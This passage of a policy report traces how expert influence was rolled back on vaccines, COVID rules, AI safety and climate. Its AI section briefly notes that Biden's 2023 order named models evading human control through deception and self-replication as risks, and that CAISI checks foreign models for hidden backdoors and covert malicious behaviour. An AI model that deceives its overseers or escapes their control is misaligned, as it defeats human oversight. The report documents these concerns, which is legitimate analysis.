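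Officials also said the governor's position on vaccines had changed. One said DeSantis had flown around the state for vaccination events but stopped in March 2021, when President Biden began promoting the vaccines. If so, the governor's view of the vaccines changed with the party of the president promoting them. But this is one official's reading of his motives, and demand for vaccination events was also falling that spring. Another official cited money as a motive, since tourism is Florida's largest industry and many of its business owners were big donors.

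Some legislators and hospitality leaders saw the same events very differently. One legislator believed public-health experts had damaged themselves through excessive caution and that Florida had done fine without long restrictions. Others suspected Democratic governors of imposing excessive measures as political retaliation. An emergency manager contrasted the pandemic with hurricanes, where half the public does not insist that a category five storm was only a category two.

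The interviews covered few people, most of them in government, so they can't show how common each view was. They are better evidence of how the governor's office overruled its experts. According to the interviewees, the office rarely answered the experts' arguments about the virus and instead controlled who could speak in public and which data people could see.

### The Great Barrington Declaration

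Some of the experts who later took office had organized as dissenters. In October 2020 three professors published the Great Barrington Declaration, which they had signed at a libertarian research institute in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. They were Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, who worked on health policy, and the epidemiologists Martin Kulldorff of Harvard and Sunetra Gupta of Oxford. They argued that lockdowns were doing serious damage through missed medical care and closed schools, and that the risk of dying from COVID-19 was more than a thousand times higher for the old than for the young. Under the "focused protection" they proposed, people at low risk would return to normal life and build up immunity through infection, while governments shielded the old and the sick until enough of the population was immune to slow the virus.

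The John Snow Memorandum, an open letter published in *The Lancet* ten days later, gave the mainstream reply. It argued that governments could not isolate the vulnerable, who live with younger people and depend on them for care. It added that nobody knew how long immunity after infection would last, and that uncontrolled spread among the young would overwhelm hospitals and leave some survivors with lasting illness. The plan's weakest point was that the declaration gave few details of how to protect, for example, a grandmother who shared an apartment with a bus driver. Its timing was also a weakness, because regulators authorized the first vaccines that December, and many people infected under the plan that autumn would have taken a risk they could have reduced by waiting. The declaration's warnings about school closures have held up better.

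Four days after the Great Barrington Declaration appeared, Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), emailed Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease scientist. Collins described it as a proposal from "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a quick and devastating rebuttal. The email became public the next year, and Jay Bhattacharya, who co-wrote the declaration, cited it as proof that officials had tried to suppress a scientific debate.

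In November 2024, Trump chose Bhattacharya, a counter-expert, for Collins's old job as NIH director. The Senate confirmed him in March 2025 by 53 votes to 47, along party lines. Bhattacharya had told senators that he wanted the agency to tolerate dissent. NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, so its director has great influence over which scientists get funding, but does not set vaccine policy or pandemic rules.

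### Kennedy's new advisers

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in February 2025, had much more direct power over vaccines. He was an unusual choice for a Republican president because he had sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2023. He had also campaigned against vaccines for years, while Trump's first administration had paid to develop the COVID-19 vaccines.

In June 2025 Kennedy removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the outside experts who recommend vaccines to the CDC. Once the CDC adopts a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the vaccine, and many states consult the recommendations when deciding which vaccines to require for schoolchildren. Kennedy accused the committee of conflicts of interest and of approving nearly every vaccine it considered, and argued that only removing every member would restore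 public confidence. The dismissed members replied that they had disclosed their interests and recused themselves from votes where they had a conflict. Kennedy had earlier assured Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and physician whose vote he needed, that he would leave the committee as it was, according to Cassidy's account at the time.

Kulldorff was among the first replacements and became the committee's chair. The new members weakened ACIP's recommendations for COVID-19 shots and for vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B.

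In August 2025 the White House fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. It said she did not share the president's agenda. Monarez told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded that she approve ACIP's recommendations in advance and dismiss career scientists without cause. Kennedy denied demanding advance approval and testified that when he asked Monarez whether she was trustworthy, she said no. Several senior CDC officials resigned in protest, and Kennedy's deputy, Jim O'Neill, took over as acting director.

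### From 17 diseases to 11

In December 2025 Trump asked the health department to compare the US childhood vaccine schedule with those of other developed countries. Kulldorff, by then a senior scientist in the department, wrote the resulting assessment with Tracy Beth Høeg, a top official at the Food and Drug Administration. On January 5, 2026 the CDC acted on it and cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child from 17 to 11. Measles, polio and whooping cough stayed on the universal list. The CDC moved others, including influenza, rotavirus and hepatitis A and B, to narrower categories, for children at high risk or for families who choose the vaccine after talking to a doctor.

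The administration gave two main reasons. One, Newsday reported, was that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than many comparable countries. The other was that a schedule like those abroad would help restore trust. Kulldorff and Høeg made this argument, citing polls that showed falling confidence in doctors and hospitals, according to California Insider. They also noted that children at high risk could still get the vaccines.

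Pediatricians replied that countries such as Denmark have smaller populations, universal health care and different disease risks. The comparison does support the claim that a competent government can reasonably recommend fewer vaccines. But to justify a change, the administration also needed to estimate how many American children would fall ill or die under each schedule, because a family without a regular doctor may miss a vaccine that is no longer routine. The argument about trust looks even weaker, because Democrats' trust in the CDC's recommendations fell sharply over roughly the same period.

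### The courts and the president's orders

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued over the changes at ACIP. On March 16, 2026, Brian Murphy, a Biden-appointed federal district judge in Massachusetts, ruled largely in their favor. He relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the same law the Energy Department broke with its panel of climate critics. Murphy found that Kennedy had ignored the requirement for a balanced committee and chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. He blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving, set aside the votes ACIP had taken under Kennedy, and blocked the January cut to the schedule.

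The administration appealed only the part of the order about the appointees. At a hearing in Boston on October 6, its lawyer argued that the order had left ACIP without enough members to act, since a court might also block any new appointees. The chief appeals judge, David Barron, questioned whether Murphy had adequately explained why he could remove the appointees. Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings.

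Meanwhile, Trump tried to change the schedule without the committee. On May 29 he signed Executive Order 14407, which directed federal agencies to align their policies with the January assessment. On August 10 he issued a list of recommended childhood vaccines in his own name. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) says the list recommends universal vaccination against 11 diseases, down from 18 by its count, and presents the change as giving parents more choice. Mosbergen (2026) reported in *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* that the August order also presses states to loosen their vaccine requirements and calls for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella shot. Merck had stopped making the separate shots for the US market by 2009.

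Trust for America's Health's *Statement in Response to Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) objects that the president bypassed the independent expert review that had produced the childhood vaccine schedule for decades. The order's legal force is uncertain. In *DELIVERING GOLD STANDARD CHILDHOOD VACCINE RECOMMENDATIONS FOR AMERICANS*, Trump (2026) told agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law", and the administration had not appealed Murphy's ruling against the January schedule.

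### Replacement as the main method

Of the five ways to undo expert influence, the Trump administration relied most on replacing people. On climate, EPA dropped the critics' scientific report and based its final rule on a reading of the law. On vaccines, critics of the mainstream view took over the advisory institutions, and the government then based its policy on what they wrote. Kulldorff co-wrote a dissenting declaration, later chaired the vaccine committee, and then co-wrote the assessment behind the new schedule.

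Replacing experts is also hard for a court to undo. Murphy's ruling blocked the new schedule and set aside the committee's votes, but it did not bring back the 17 members Kennedy had removed or the CDC officials who had resigned. With the old advisers gone and the new ones blocked, the president started issuing vaccine recommendations himself, in effect taking that work away from experts.

State legislatures also moved decisions away from experts by giving themselves the power to end emergencies and cancel health orders. These changes may last longer than Kennedy's, because a new health secretary could appoint a different vaccine committee within weeks, while an Ohio health board will not be able to ban gatherings again unless the legislature votes to restore that power.

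## AI safety from the 2023 executive order to the renamed institute

AI safety experts had a much shorter period of influence than climate scientists or public-health officials. President Joe Biden formally made their concerns part of federal policy in an executive order on October 30, 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. The experts also had no law like the Clean Air Act or state health codes to support their work. Nearly everything they gained in Washington depended on that order, a new office inside an existing agency, and voluntary promises from companies.

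### The extinction statement

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a public issue within months. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. No leading company paused. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...".

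Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories to the AI extinction statement, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that leaders from Meta had not signed. Even so, climate scientists had rarely had such support from the companies whose products they warned about.

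The sentence proposed no policy, which probably helped it attract signatures. Even so, within two weeks UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the experts' warning and proposed steps toward global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that Guterres presented a divided field as a united one. Some experts expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task, to be entirely beneficial. Others doubted that it would transform society at all. Fisher and Severini add that technical knowledge alone could not settle these disputes, which depended on beliefs about history and technological change. Political leaders often deferred to AI experts anyway, partly because any regulation would need the cooperation of the companies building the systems.

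By November 2023, 15 companies had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on the safety, security and transparency of their AI, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023).

### What Biden's order required

Executive Order 14110 went further and imposed a legal duty. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

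- making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception

AI safety researchers had worried about deceptive, uncontrollable systems for years, mostly outside government. Their concern was now part of a federal definition.

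The order told the Commerce Department to require any company developing such a model to report its training plans and how it protected the training process from attackers. The company also had to report who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) and how it protected them. It had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government issued guidance, those results had to cover whether the model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities, or replicate itself.

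Commerce could define which models were covered, but until it did, the threshold was 10^26 computing operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so in practice the rule covered facilities that could train a reportable model within several weeks. No publicly known model had passed the 10^26 threshold when Biden signed the order, which was meant to prepare for the next generation of models.

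The reporting section gave officials no power to stop a company from releasing a model, even if the company reported alarming test results. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, and conservative critics called this an abuse of the law. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

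Most of Biden's 2023 executive order concerned matters other than safety. It set out eight principles, which also covered workers, consumers, privacy and the immigration of skilled workers. One required AI policy to be consistent with his administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". An engineer worried about AI-designed pathogens and a lawyer worried about biased hiring software could both find their agenda in it. That created a broad Democratic coalition and gave Republicans a reason to treat the whole order as a Democratic program.

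### Bletchley, Seoul and the safety institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The 28 countries represented there, including the United States and China, and the European Union all agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused them or lost control of them. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks but accepted no binding rules.

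On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union, without China, agreed with ten companies on a more practical plan to test new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) also records the launch of Britain's AI Safety Institute, which aimed to have tests ready for models due the following year.

The United States announced its own institute during the summit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It also said the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models.

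The institute was the clearest case of the government hiring AI safety experts as well as consulting them. In April 2024 it made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions and then founded a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities. A consortium attached to the institute brought in companies, academics and civil society groups. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major models. But Congress had not created the institute by law, and companies could refuse to take part.

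Company commitments reached their high point at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including xAI and China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks stating what level of risk from a model they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also signed a statement on shared risk thresholds. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

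In Seoul, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a network of government safety institutes. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* gives the American institute's founding principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The network first met in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election.

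### From a campaign promise to a revocation

Trump had opposed Biden's order almost from the start. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel it on his first day in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech (The Washington Times, 2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform with two sentences on AI. Republicans pledged to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place they supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The passage did not mention weapons, testing or loss of control.

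Some conservatives objected more to Biden's method. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree" (quoted in R Street's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*).

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. It was the 59th of 78 orders and memoranda that he cancelled in one document, the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). In the opening paragraphs he attacked diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI. The 78 also included Biden's main orders on the climate crisis and several on the COVID-19 response, so Trump undid measures associated with all three expert communities at once.

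New presidents often revoke their predecessors' orders, so the AI order's place on the list of revocations is weak evidence of a partisan motive. The Republican platform, in which the party had described the order as left-wing six months earlier, is stronger evidence. Trump also cancelled the whole order without first asking any agency which parts had worked. Together, these facts fit the definition of a partisan reversal, though Republicans also had economic objections.

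Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The new national policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. AI systems had to be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In the text published by the Federal Register (2025), the word "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's revoked order.

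Trump also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order and assigned it to his science adviser, his national security adviser and his special adviser for AI and crypto, the venture capitalist David Sacks. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. Trump did not name the policies that were holding AI back, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, so the work of AI safety experts would continue only where his advisers judged it useful.

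### Vance in Paris

The third summit took place in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title, and gave most of the program to investment and economic opportunity. Vice President J. D. Vance led the American delegation, which reportedly included nobody from the AI Safety Institute.

Vance opened by saying that he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety (quoted in GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He then made four points. The administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" and make the United States other countries' preferred partner. It would resist excessive regulation, which "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025). It would keep American AI free of ideological bias and censorship.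 It would also make sure that AI created jobs for American workers. In the speech's most quoted line, near the end, Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Vance qualified that line by saying he did not mean that all concerns about safety should "go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) emphasized this caveat. Vance also promised to stop foreign adversaries from stealing American AI or using it as a weapon. He suggested that when a large company asks for safety rules, officials should check whether the rules would protect the public or the company. He treated AI safety mainly as a matter of regulation and speech, and hardly discussed whether developers could control their models.

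The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 countries signed the summit's joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States did not. Britain also declined, complaining that the statement lacked "practical clarity". Refusing to sign was not a clear rejection of AI safety, because the statement contained little about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement, called the summit a missed opportunity for that reason.

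France had also begun to retreat from AI regulation before Trump's election. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules about 18 months later. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the cost of complying with the act could kill the company. No change of ruling party had occurred in France during that period, so commercial interest could weaken a government's support for AI safety without a partisan reversal.

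### Britain renames its institute

On February 14, three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team to work on criminal misuse with the interior ministry, and would no longer study bias or freedom of speech.

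The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies the social effects of AI, was disappointed. One of its directors, Michael Birtwhistle, thought the government was turning from safety to national security (UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the renamed institute would drop "the risks of AI" and focus on cybersecurity and crime.

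That was an exaggeration. Ten days after the announcement, the government cited Bengio's international report on AI safety in a statement to Parliament and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The institute, which a Conservative government founded and a Labour government renamed, dropped bias research from its agenda but kept research on catastrophic risk.

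### Lutnick's new center

The American institute kept its old name for the first four months of Trump's term. But in March 2025, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, NIST told scientists in its partner network to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and to prioritize reducing ideological bias.

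On June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The table compares the old institute's mission, from Commerce's announcements of November 2023 and May 2024, with CAISI's tasks, from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

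| Area of work | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Standards | Develop standards for safety, security and testing | Develop guidelines on security and help industry write voluntary standards |
| Model tests | Test advanced models for potential and emerging risks | Test for "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyber, biological and chemical threats |
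| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned |
| Outside partners | Academia, industry, government and civil society | AI developers, private evaluators and other federal agencies |
| Foreign AI systems | Not mentioned | Assess adversaries' models for capabilities, hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Coordinate research and testing with allied institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and secure US dominance of standards |

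CAISI stayed at NIST and kept the institute's voluntary agreements and its tests for the best-known dangers. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* therefore described its main role as "more or less the same". Carvao (2025) saw a choice between two visions of AI governance, one concerned with long-term risk and public accountability, the other with innovation, speed and competition. The table supports both readings. Most of the staff's daily work would stay the same, as FedScoop suggested, but the reasons for it would now fit Carvao's account.

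The word "demonstrable" may matter most for AI safety experts. Testers can demonstrate that a model helps a novice plan a chemical attack, but they can't demonstrate in the same way that a future model will escape its developers' control, a possibility that much of the field exists to study in advance. Biden's order had named loss of human control as a danger alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but Lutnick left it out of his list. He mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only as something to look for in adversaries' systems. But his examples were not exhaustive, so the statement did not prevent CAISI from studying the same behavior in American models.

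### The administration's reasons

Trump's officials argued that the United States had more to lose from falling behind China than from the risks of AI, though they did not claim that AI was harmless. According to this argument, if a Chinese company built the most capable systems first, American caution would not have made the world safer, and Beijing would have more influence over how everyone used AI. Critics had warned in 2023 that Biden's order could end the country's lead over China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia suffered record losses.

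The argument is much stronger against measures that delay American companies than against measures that inform the government. Biden's reporting requirement did not make companies wait for permission. Biden also took competition with China seriously and tightened export controls on advanced chips to slow China's progress. The two administrations disagreed less about the rivalry than about whether safety work would put the United States at a disadvantage.

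Officials also argued that it was too early for rules. Vance warned that overregulation would deter innovators from taking the risks that progress requires (Voice of America's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*). The White House called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Rules written before anyone knows how a technology will cause harm may target the wrong thing, and small companies find it harder than large ones to pay for compliance.

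This applied poorly to the 10^26 threshold, which only a few very rich companies could hope to reach, but better to the rest of Biden's order. For example, he had told agencies to build NIST's voluntary risk framework into their guidance for power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and then to take steps toward making appropriate parts of that guidance mandatory. A business owner could reasonably doubt that such standards would stay voluntary.

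The ideological objection was the most partisan. Kraus reports that many Republicans believed "AI safety" was a polite name for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship on race and gender. The AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's risk framework.

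Republicans had some basis for this. Biden had explicitly tied AI policy to equity, and officials, companies and campaigners used "safety" for everything from racial bias to human extinction. However, Lutnick gave no example of a national security standard that had restricted speech, and the institute had no power to impose standards. Kraus suggests that the administration came to distrust all discussion of AI risk because small parts of it touched on divisive subjects. A dispute about language and race therefore harmed researchers studying biological weapons, most of whom had played little part in it.

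### The India summit

The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in a developing country. India called it the AI Impact Summit and organized it around what AI could do for people, the planet and economic progress. Nearly 90 countries and international organizations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a final declaration supporting wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation on making it secure and trustworthy. Several leading companies separately promised to share data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages.

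The US position had not changed since Paris. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and head of the US delegation, told the summit that the administration rejected global governance of AI. American officials could sign the declaration because it committed them to almost nothing.

| Summit | Main commitments | Who declined to sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Shared research on frontier risks; government testing of new models | No country represented; China was not part of the testing agreement |
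| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety frameworks from 16 companies; a network of safety institutes | China, for the ministers' statement |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive, sustainable and accessible AI; large private and public investments | The United States and Britain |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI; voluntary cooperation; data on how people use AI | No leading AI power |

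The number of signatories to a summit statement is a poor measure of AI safety experts' influence. The Seoul ministers' statement had fewer than a third as many supporters as the New Delhi declaration, but companies in Seoul made promises that outsiders could check. By 2026 the summits were larger and the promises made at them were vaguer.

### Law, name, staff and agenda

AI safety experts lost one important legal requirement, that companies report on their largest models. The institute lost no legal powers because it had never had any. The legal damage was smaller than in the climate case because a later president could restore the reporting requirement with a new order.

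The British institute dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025, and the American one did so in June. The network that Raimondo had launched became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United States still a member. The administration renamed the American body again in 2026, as CAISSI. The German Marshall Fund advises that European officials who want American cooperation should talk about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, privacy or children's safety without calling any of it AI safety. If that advice is sound, the experts can continue much of their work as long as they stop calling it AI safety.

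The institute's founding director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. But Trump's appointees left model testing to technical staff at NIST instead of filling the institute with counter-experts, as Kennedy did with the vaccine committee. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described continuing security tests with CAISI. Testers need access to unreleased models and the skill to attack them, and few critics of AI safety had either.

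The experts lost influence mostly over the agenda. Biden's officials had asked whether a model was safe for the public, while Trump's asked whether it threatened national security and whether it helped the United States compete. In September 2025, CAISI released its first major publication since the renaming, an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It found that they performed worse than leading American models, were easier for attackers to hijack, and more often repeated the Chinese government's positions. The staff used many methods that AI safety researchers had developed, and Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance in AI.

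## The view that organized opponents made expertise partisan

Republican presidential nominees promised action on global warming in 1988 and 2008, yet in 2026 a Republican administration repealed the main scientific finding behind federal limits on vehicle emissions. Some historians and sociologists attribute this shift to organized opposition, arguing that people with financial or ideological motives persuaded one party to reject the experts.

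The best-known version of this view is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. It follows a few physicists, prominent since the Cold War, who disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming, though they had done little research on most of these subjects. Tobacco companies had already found they didn't need to prove cigarettes safe if they could keep the question open. Oreskes and Conway think the physicists acted less for money than from a belief that environmental regulation would lead to socialism. Three of them, Frederick Seitz, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which Columbia Journalism Review describes as conservative.

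Sociologists call the opposition a countermovement, a movement that forms to stop another. *Foundations of climate change denial* (2025) dates it to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, when environmentalists were winning worldwide support and the Soviet collapse had left activists on the far right looking for a new cause. By then, according to *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states* (2022), opponents of regulation had seen direct attacks on environmental programs provoke a backlash in the Reagan years and had concluded that attacking the science was safer. The sociologist Robert Brulle, quoted in Drexel University's *Not Just the Koch Brothers*, compares the countermovement to a Broadway play. The audience sees the stars, who are dissenting scientists and conservative politicians, but conservative foundations are the producers and script writers.

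### From donors to party loyalty

The theory describes five steps:

1. Donors fund think tanks. Companies had learned from disputes over pesticides and cigarettes that people distrust an industry's own scientists, and an independent institute can make the same argument more credibly.
2. The think tanks promote dissenting scientists. McCright and Dunlap (2003), in *Defeating Kyoto*, identified five leading American climate skeptics and found that four had been fellows or advisers at conservative think tanks.
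3. The scientists and think tanks stress uncertainty. They don't have to show that the planet isn't warming, only that it is too early to act.
4. The think tanks supply politicians with arguments and witnesses. In August 1996, for example, the Competitive Enterprise Institute published a briefing book for congressional candidates that included a two-page position on global warming.
5. Activists make the position a test of party loyalty. From 2008 Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, asked politicians to pledge to oppose any climate law that raised government revenue overall. Hundreds signed, nearly all of them Republicans. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who supported a carbon tax, badly lost his primary in South Carolina, though he had also angered voters by supporting the bank bailout.

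### Books, money and language

In a 2008 study, Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman examined 141 English-language books, published from 1972 to 2005, that denied or played down environmental problems. Of these, 130 (92%) had an author with a position at a conservative think tank or were published by one. Only two of the six books from the 1970s had such a link, compared with all 14 from the 1980s. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* (2024) also cites the 92% figure. The researchers also searched the websites of 50 conservative think tanks interested in the environment and found skeptical material on 45.

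These figures show who spread skepticism but not who started it. An author who already doubted the danger of pesticides would naturally look for a sympathetic publisher. The researchers also didn't count how many books on the other side had authors with ties to environmental groups, so it is hard to know how unusual 92% is.

In *Institutionalizing delay*, Brulle examined the funding of 91 organizations in the climate countermovement, which had a combined income of just over $900 million a year from 2003 to 2010. Many of these organizations also worked on taxes, welfare or defense, so the sum is not a budget for climate denial, though journalists have often treated it as one. Foundations that Brulle could identify gave about $64 million a year, or 7% of the total. He also found signs that donors were increasingly giving through intermediaries that hide their names, which makes public records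 less informative about recent funding.

The sociologist Justin Farrell studied whether climate-skeptical organizations with corporate funding had a different message from those without it. He collected 40,785 texts on climate change that 164 skeptical organizations produced from 1993 to 2013, and used a program to identify topics from words that tend to appear together. *Study looks at the role of corporate funding in climate change discussion* (Shelton, 2015) reports that organizations with corporate funding increasingly wrote that climate change was a natural cycle and that carbon dioxide was beneficial. Groups without such funding wrote about different things.

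In a companion paper, Farrell (2015), in *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, measured whether the skeptics' language had spread. He turned each text into a list of numbers representing its vocabulary, and compared the lists with a standard formula called cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Suppose a think tank's article uses "warming" three times and "cycle" four times, while a newspaper story uses "warming" four times and "cycle" three times. Multiplying the matching counts and adding the products gives 24. Each text's list of counts has a length of 5, the square root of 3² + 4². Dividing 24 by 5 × 5 gives a score of 0.96. Texts that share no words score 0. Farrell first grouped related words, so two texts could be similar without using identical terms.

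Farrell found that news coverage and presidents' statements had grown more similar to the skeptics' texts over the two decades. Texts from groups funded by ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations resembled the news coverage more than other groups' texts did. The funded groups also held more central positions in the network of people linking the skeptical organizations. A group's position didn't depend on how much corporate money it received. Farrell takes this as a sign that having any corporate ties gave a group access to an influential circle.

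But texts can share vocabulary and still disagree. A newspaper that rebuts the claim that warming is a natural cycle has to use many of the same words as the skeptics. The presidents in the sample included Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, who did not adopt the skeptics' views. Companies may also have funded groups that were already publishing views the companies favored. Farrell's results are therefore better evidence that corporate-funded groups shared a message than that they persuaded anyone.

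### The Luntz memo

The Republican pollster Frank Luntz put the strategy in writing in a memo that leaked after the 2002 elections. He warned Republicans that the environment was probably their weakest issue and told them to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate" on global warming. Voters believed that scientists disagreed, he wrote, and would change their views on warming if they thought the science was settled. He added that the debate was closing against Republicans but they still had time to challenge the science, according to CorpWatch's *USA: Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy*.

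Luntz based much of his advice on focus groups. He recommended "climate change" over "global warming" because it sounded less frightening. One participant said "climate change" sounded like going from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale. George W. Bush used "global warming" often in speeches in 2001 and hardly at all in 2002. Luntz also advised against relying on general economic arguments, which appealed to business audiences but not to most voters.

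The memo is rare written evidence that at least one influential strategist saw doubt about science as a way to win elections. It is weaker evidence of effect, because Bush had already cited incomplete scientific knowledge when he rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. In a 2006 Frontline interview, Luntz confirmed he wrote the passage but said he had never worked for the Bush administration. He also said he had begun the research in 1995, when the science was less certain, and would no longer include that paragraph. In 2019 he told Senate Democrats that a wildfire had almost destroyed his home and that rising seas and melting ice were real, The New Republic reported.

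### Did the campaign need to reach the public?

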